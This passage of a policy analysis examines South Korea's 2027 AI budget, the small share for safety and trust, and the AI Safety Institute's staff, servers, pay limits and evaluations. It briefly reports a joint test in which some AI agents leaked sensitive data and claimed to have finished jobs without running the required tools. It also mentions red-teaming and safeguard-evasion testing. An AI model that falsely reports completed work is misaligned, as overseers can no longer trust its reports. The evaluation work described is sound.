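But spending on processors does not explain why safety's share fell in 2027. That spending grew by 85%, the same rate as the rest of the ministry's AI budget. If processors are excluded, safety's share still falls, from 0.67% in 2026 to 0.49% in 2027.

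The ratio between the two lines shows the change more clearly. These figures come from the growth rates and the processor and data budgets, and assume that all processor and data purchases count as performance and infrastructure spending.

| Won spent on performance and infrastructure per won of safety | 2026 | 2027 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whole performance and infrastructure line | 141 | 224 |
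| Without processors | 38 | 84 |
| Without processors and training data | 36 | 55 |

Without processors, the 2026 ratio is close to the 36 to 1 of 2024, before the state began buying processors in bulk. Processors therefore account for nearly all of the rise between those years. From 2026 to 2027, the ratio more than doubles even without processors, partly because the training data budget jumps. If training data is also excluded, performance and infrastructure spending still roughly doubles, from about 730 billion won to 1.5 trillion, while safety and trust spending grows by 36%.

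Lee Ju-hee's headline ratio of 224 to 1 exaggerates the imbalance in the 2027 plan, and 55 to 1 is a fairer figure. Her conclusion still holds, because even 55 to 1 is worse than the comparable ratio a year earlier.

These ratios don't show whether 27.4 billion won is enough. That depends on how many systems need testing, how difficult and expensive they are to test, and what the evaluators can do with the money. Even a large share could be inadequate if the country had neglected the work for years.

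The share is more useful as evidence of priorities. Only about 1.7 won of every 1,000 won the ministry adds to its AI budget in 2027 goes to safety and trust. Keeping the ratio at its 2026 level of 141 to 1 would have required a safety and trust budget of about 43.5 billion won. That is 16 billion won more than the proposal, or the price of about 42 of the 10,000 processors the ministry plans to buy. Returning to 36 to 1 would have required 143 billion won more than the proposal, which is still less than 4% of the processor budget. The ministry could have found these sums if it had considered the work important and had people to do it.

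Lee Ju-hee made a similar comparison for nuclear power four days before the audit. *이재명정부, 원자력 진흥 vs 규제 예산→10.3배로 커져* (정, 2026) reports that spending on promoting nuclear power would be 10.3 times spending on safety regulation in the 2027 proposal, up from 5.2 times in 2022. Spending on promotion grew by 109.5% over those five years, and spending on regulation grew by 4.6%.

The AI ratio is five times as high even without processors and data. Part of that difference is reasonable, because nuclear regulators review a reactor's design before approving it, which requires a large permanent staff even if the country builds few reactors. They are now reviewing a new small reactor and writing technical standards for that type. The science ministry's safety and trust line pays for a mixture of research and testing, so it need not reach the same ratio. The nuclear figures are more useful as a warning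 that safety budgets can stay flat while promotion budgets double, even in a field where few people dispute the need for regulation.

Japan's AI budget also has a separate heading for governance and trustworthiness. *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府), puts 1.1 billion yen of the 502.7 billion yen AI budget for fiscal 2026 under that heading. That is 0.22%, slightly lower than the Korean share. But 387.3 billion yen of Japan's budget goes to developing foundation models for robots and other physical AI. Without that item, Japan's share is 0.95%, about twice Korea's share without processors. The headings are also unstable. In the earlier budget request, the Cabinet Office listed 3.6 billion yen out of 188.9 billion, or 1.9%, for "ensuring the appropriateness of AI", though the total left out some items that had no price yet. Japan also files programmes with several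 purposes under whichever heading fits best, and omits those whose AI spending it cannot separate. The comparison therefore shows only that a share well below 1% is not unique to Korea.

### The December vote

The National Assembly kept the ministry's AI budget at 9.4 trillion won on 2 December, but the ministry's summary of the decision gives no new figure for safety and trust. 박's report on the enacted budget covers processors, data, the megaprojects and basic research. It does not mention the safety and trust line or the money Bae had promised to try to secure for running the vulnerability centre.

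The published AI budget of 9.4 trillion won is rounded, so the actual budget could have grown by up to about 19 billion won without changing that figure. If all of that went to safety and trust, the safety and trust line would be about 46.6 billion won, or 0.5% of the AI budget. A larger increase would have required cuts to other AI programmes. Without evidence of either, it is most reasonable to assume that the line is still close to 27.4 billion won.

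The Assembly could have added more. It raised total government spending above the proposal for the first time in five years, as 박 reported. The net increase of 4.1 trillion won was about 150 times the safety and trust line. The ministry said in October that it would announce AI safety measures in December. If those measures need more money than the Assembly has approved, the ministry will have to move it from other programmes or wait for a supplementary budget.

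## What the safety money pays for

The AI Safety Institute has a 2026 budget of 8.9 billion won (about $6.7 million), five servers and six people who do technical testing. More money would pay for computers and more posts, but would not by itself lift public-sector pay limits or get developers to hand over unreleased models. The science ministry promised safety measures for December 2026, but by 5 December it did not appear to have published them.

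### An institute inside ETRI

Before setting up the institute, officials visited Britain, the United States and Japan to see how their institutes worked. They decided that it would have three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology, and occupy one floor of a research building in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Ten ETRI employees and some staff on loan from other organisations would run it at first, and about 20 more people would join from 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*.

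The institute opened on 27 November 2024 to deal with risks from AI's technical limits, from misuse and from loss of control. Twenty-four companies, universities and research bodies agreed to cooperate with it. At the opening, its director, Kim Myung-joo, also promised to help Korean AI companies reduce risks that make them less competitive (Asia Business Daily, *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*). That help can conflict with the institute's safety work when a test makes a Korean model look bad.

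The 8.9 billion won figure comes from data that the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon obtained from the ministry and the institute, as 김 reported in September. There is no comparable figure for 2025 or 2027. If the money comes from the ministry's safety and trust budget line, the institute receives about 44% of that line in 2026, and the rest goes to work such as research grants and deepfake projects.

The institute's prospects for 2027 depend on where its funding comes from. In this budget line, spending on AI safety technology nearly doubles, while everything else appears to stay at about 12.2 billion won. If the institute's money comes from the flat part, it already takes up nearly three-quarters of that part and has little room to grow. It would have more room if it received some of the new research money. The state could also be paying for the institute through its general contribution to ETRI,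 in which case the institute's budget can't be inferred from this line.

The institute's total headcount is uncertain too. Under the 2024 plan it would now have about 30 people, not counting those on loan. The evaluation office has seven people, one of whom works on law and standards.

### Six, 34 and 200

Lee Jeong-heon compared South Korea's remaining six AI safety evaluation staff with 34 in the United States and about 200 in Britain (Edaily, *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'*, 2026).

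The three counts cover different groups of staff. The British figure includes everyone at the country's AI Security Institute, even people who never test a model. The Korean figure leaves out two of the Korean institute's three divisions. 김 describes the 34 Americans only as "related" staff, which could mean evaluators or everyone at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American equivalent.

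| | Staff cited | Who is counted | Planned staff | Budget (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 | Technical evaluators | About 30 in the whole institute (2024 plan) | 8.9 |
| United States | 34 | Unclear | 80 | 23.2 |
| Japan | 31 | Unclear | 60 in 2026, later 200 | Over 80 |
| Britain | About 200 | Whole institute | No figure | 121.6 |

A fairer comparison with Britain would use its technical staff, who number more than 100. Even that figure slightly overstates Britain's side, because some of them probably develop safeguards, which in Korea would be the technology division's job. But no plausible correction would close a gap of about 17 to one.

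The comparison with the United States changes if the 34 people are the American centre's entire staff and the Korean institute reached its planned size. The two would then be about the same size, as would Japan's, and Korea would have a normal-sized institute with few people testing models. The other countries are expanding their institutes, though, and I have seen no similar plan for Korea.

Britain's budget is nearly 14 times Korea's, and the United States' is 2.6 times Korea's. Japan reached its figure through a supplementary budget, so it may not spend as much every year. Britain and the United States spend 600 to 700 million won per staff member, if the staff counts cover each whole organisation. Korea would spend about 300 million with a staff of 30. Spending on computing probably explains part of the difference.

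### Five servers

The institute rents two of its five servers from a private cloud company. Lee Jeong-heon's office said the servers are not enough to test models with trillions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or models without safeguards.

A server for this kind of work typically holds eight processors, so the institute's five servers may have about 40. The ministry plans to buy 10,000 for its frontier model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs two terabytes of memory, more than most such servers have on their processors. One copy could therefore occupy two of the institute's servers, and testers usually want to run many copies at once because they have to repeat each attack many times.

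This mainly limits tests of open models, which anyone can download and run. Evaluators normally reach closed models, such as those of OpenAI or Anthropic, through the developer's own computers. But it is most important for a state evaluator to be able to run open models, because nobody can withdraw them after release. In July 2026 the American centre tested an open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, for biological risks, ways around its safeguards and help with cyberattacks.

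Buying enough hardware would be expensive for the institute. At the average price the ministry budgeted in 2026, one eight-processor server costs about 1.1 billion won, an eighth of the institute's yearly budget. The ministry could easily provide more computing power, because giving the institute 1% of the state's share of the 2025 processors would more than triple what it has. Britain already does something similar by giving its institute priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion.

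### Two years of evaluations

From January 2025 to April 2026 the institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, or between two and three a month, which is a lot for six people. It's hard to know how thorough the tests were, because the institute published only the models' names and what it had tested for. Running a fixed set of questions through a model can take a day or two, but finding out whether an agent could break into a company's network takes much longer.

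The secrecy led some people to question what the institute was doing. 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, reports that people in the industry thought the institute withheld detailed results because they would have shown how far Korean models, including those in the sovereign model programme, lag behind foreign ones. The ministry that runs that programme also oversees the institute through ETRI, which is a good argument for making the institute more independent, even if nobody ever asked it to withhold results.

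Its first detailed report, on a joint test with Singapore's institute, came out in June 2026. The researchers gave AI agents ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved, and checked whether they leaked sensitive data. Agents looked up or passed on information they should have left alone, through poor judgement. Some that were good at their tasks still handled data unsafely, and some said they had finished a job when they hadn't run the tools it required. The results are useful, but the report labels the models only A, B and C, so a company choosing an agent can't tell which ones to avoid.

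Kim said the institute would publish as much as possible from then on unless the company concerned refused, which would let the companies with the worst results keep them private.

The institute has also built a platform for evaluating models, which staff demonstrated when 정 visited its test site for an article published in October. They use the site to test the latest Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cyber security and national security, and to see what agents do when they act on their own. The institute has its own test data in Korean. Testing in Korean is probably where it can add most, because a model can be safer in one language than in another and foreign evaluators have less reason to check Korean.

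Much of the institute's other work is international. The ministry signed agreements with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and Anthropic on 18 June, and the institute signed one with OpenAI on 17 June. The plans with OpenAI include joint tests in Korean, and those with Anthropic include red-teaming autonomous agents and sharing information on cyber threats. In October, 30 researchers and engineers from the Korean and Japanese institutes held their first joint technical workshop (日本時事新聞, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). The Korean side presented its work on attacking models that handle several kinds of input, such as images and text.

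In the interview *AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다* (김, 2026), Kim looks back on the two years and says the main achievement is that Korea can now look for dangers before an AI system goes into use. Kim's examples are safety evaluations for the sovereign model programme and checks on systems at Kakao and the National Assembly.

The institute tests the sovereign models, so the state has an outside check on the models it is paying for. But the contest's published scoring gives no points for safety, so teams have no published incentive to do well on the tests. The public also can't see how the teams compare. The ministry could fix both problems in the third round at almost no cost.

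### What the director says is missing

The first item on Kim's list is access to models before release. Kim said that companies do not let the institute test models just because it wants to, and that Korea will have to secure access through diplomacy and law. Kim said this five months after the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that those agreements did not settle the question of access. An evaluator that sees a model only after launch can still warn people about it, but the best time to get the model changed has passed.

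Korean companies should be easier to persuade, since the state gives some of them processors and could ask for access in return. It has much less leverage over American developers, which might reasonably ask what six testers would find that the larger British institute had not. Money would help indirectly, because a stronger institute would have a better case for access.

Kim has also asked the government for a test facility that Korean companies could share. It would have no connection to outside networks, so an agent that misbehaved during a test could not damage other systems. Kim did not give a price or say whether the government had agreed. Tests of agents already need more computing than question-and-answer tests, because the agent has to work through a long task in a simulated environment many times.

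After an accident, investigators need logs of what the user asked for and what the AI did to tell whether the user or the system was at fault. Getting these logs from abroad is mostly a legal problem, and Kim wants a procedure for doing so when an accident harms people in Korea.

Specialists are also scarce, and the institute needs several kinds. Someone who can judge whether a model would help make a chemical weapon is unlikely to know much about addiction in teenagers. Kim wants private companies to take over part of this work, with the institute helping them reach an international standard. That would divide the work among more organisations, but someone would have to pay the companies, and those paid by developers would have a reason to be lenient.

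The institute is also taking on more work. On 12 November it and the ministry launched a group of 80 members of the public who report AI errors and dangers. The institute checks their reports and passes them on to companies. It also plans to open a website in early 2027 where anyone can report harm. Both projects are sensible, but they could easily take up the time of people who would otherwise test models.

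### Eight people for high-impact AI

The AI Basic Act has special rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, for instance in hiring, lending, medicine and education. The National Information Society Agency (NIA) helps put these rules into practice. It must advise businesses, support impact assessments and prepare a system of checks.

Eight NIA employees do this work, and all of them have other duties. The agency's plan puts the work at about 30%, according to 최 (2026), in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*. If that means 30% of each person's time, the eight amount to about two and a half full-time staff to advise every bank, hospital and employer that might need it. Kim Sun-min, a lawmaker from the small Rebuilding Korea Party, raised the figures at the NIA's audit on 15 October. The agency's head more or less conceded that staffing had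 been inadequate and said he would consider adding staff.

Money is probably the main obstacle here. The work needs lawyers, auditors and industry specialists, who are easier to find than experts in attacking frontier models. Ten full-time staff at 100 million won each would cost 1 billion won a year, less than 4% of the 2027 safety and trust budget line. The rules are already in force, so a shortage of staff affects companies now. A lender that can't get an answer on whether its credit-scoring system is high-impact may guess wrong or delay using it.

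### Would more money bring in more testers?

The science ministry tried to hire AI specialists in 2026 and mostly failed. In July it set up a unit to build public AI services itself instead of paying contractors. The unit advertised 26 fixed-term civil service posts and selected 11 people, but four withdrew, leaving an expected seven hires. 서 (2026), in *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*, blames pay. The normal salary ceiling is below 100 million won for 23 of the 26 posts. Korean AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned an average of about 107 million won in early 2025, and some at large companies make about 200 million with bonuses.

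The ministry wanted 6.77 billion won to run the unit in 2027. The opposition People Power Party wanted to cut all of it, partly because the unit could not fill its posts and partly because other programmes already build similar services. Safety bodies that can't fill their funded posts may also lose the money the next year.

I think the case shows something narrower than the lesson often drawn from it, that a budget cannot buy staff. The unit's 2026 and 2027 budgets include only 686 million won in total for salaries. That is about 26 million won for each of 26 people over the two years, so either the ministry planned to pay most of them from another account or it never budgeted for a full team. The four people who withdrew after being selected are better evidence that the jobs were unattractive, although they may have had reasons other than pay.

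ETRI's employees are not under civil-service pay rules, so those ceilings do not apply directly to the AI Safety Institute. But the state also limits pay at its research institutes, whose staff got only the general public-sector rise of 3.9% for 2027. A good tester at the institute can presumably earn more at a company, and rises of that size will not close the gap.

Paying market salaries would not cost much. Twenty more testers at 200 million won each would cost 4 billion won a year, which is nearly half of the institute's 2026 budget but only 15% of the 2027 safety and trust line. The ministry plans to spend almost as much as that whole line, 25 billion won, on specialists for generative AI in 2027, according to 서's report on the budget proposal. The institute does not have permission to offer such salaries, or enough candidates to offer them to.

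This is the best argument for Lee Jeong-heon's plan to give the institute its own budget and control over hiring. The institute is now part of a large laboratory, where paying one group of researchers far more than the rest would cause resentment. A separate institute could set its own pay only if the law exempted it from the usual limits, because the budget office could otherwise hold down salaries there, as it does at ETRI. The institute would also have to do its own administration, which would be a burden for an organisation of perhaps 30 people.

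If the institute became independent of ETRI but the ministry still proposed its budget each year, it would still depend on the people responsible for the sovereign models it tests. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish results might protect the institute better than a new legal form.

Training AI testers takes longer than any of this. ThinkforBL, the AI reliability company, runs its own courses and has helped organise hackathons where developers practise checking AI systems. A state programme could expand such courses fairly cheaply, but people who started in 2027 would need some years to become experienced testers. Until then, the institute could borrow staff from universities and companies, as it did when it opened.

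### The December measures

Work on new safety measures began shortly before the October audit. On 30 September the ministry formed a working group with people from outside government to write a master plan for a "national AI safety ecosystem", as Edaily reported in *'국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜' 속도…민관협의체 10월 본격 가동* (2026). A week later, Edaily reported that safety measures would follow in December. The master plan and the December measures are probably the same plan, or parts of it, though the ministry may publish them separately.

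On 25 November, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told a strategy meeting that Korea should first become competitive in every area of AI and build up successful examples, and would then "on that basis" prepare a comprehensive response to social effects and threats. Bae also said that a country's competitiveness will depend on how safely it turns AI's independent decisions into economic value. 연 (2026) reported the remarks in *배경훈 "AI 자율 행동 확산...종합 대응 마련할 것"*. Putting competitiveness first is a little surprising from a minister who had said in September that safety must speed up alongside capability.

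No funding for the measures has been announced. The cabinet approved the 2027 budget proposal on 1 September, a month before the working group existed, so any money already in it was for earlier plans. The next regular opportunity to fund them is the 2028 budget, whose money would not reach the institute until that year. The first deadline for that budget has passed, but a plan published in December could still influence the spending requests due in May.

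Cheaper steps, such as reserving existing processors for safety tests or making early access a condition of state support, could come sooner. At the November meeting, Yoon Hye-sun, a law professor at Hanyang University, proposed licensing AI researchers and developers and introducing liability insurance for AI. Insurance would put much of the cost on companies, and insurers would have their own reasons to ask how well a system had been tested. This approach would still need people who can do the testing.
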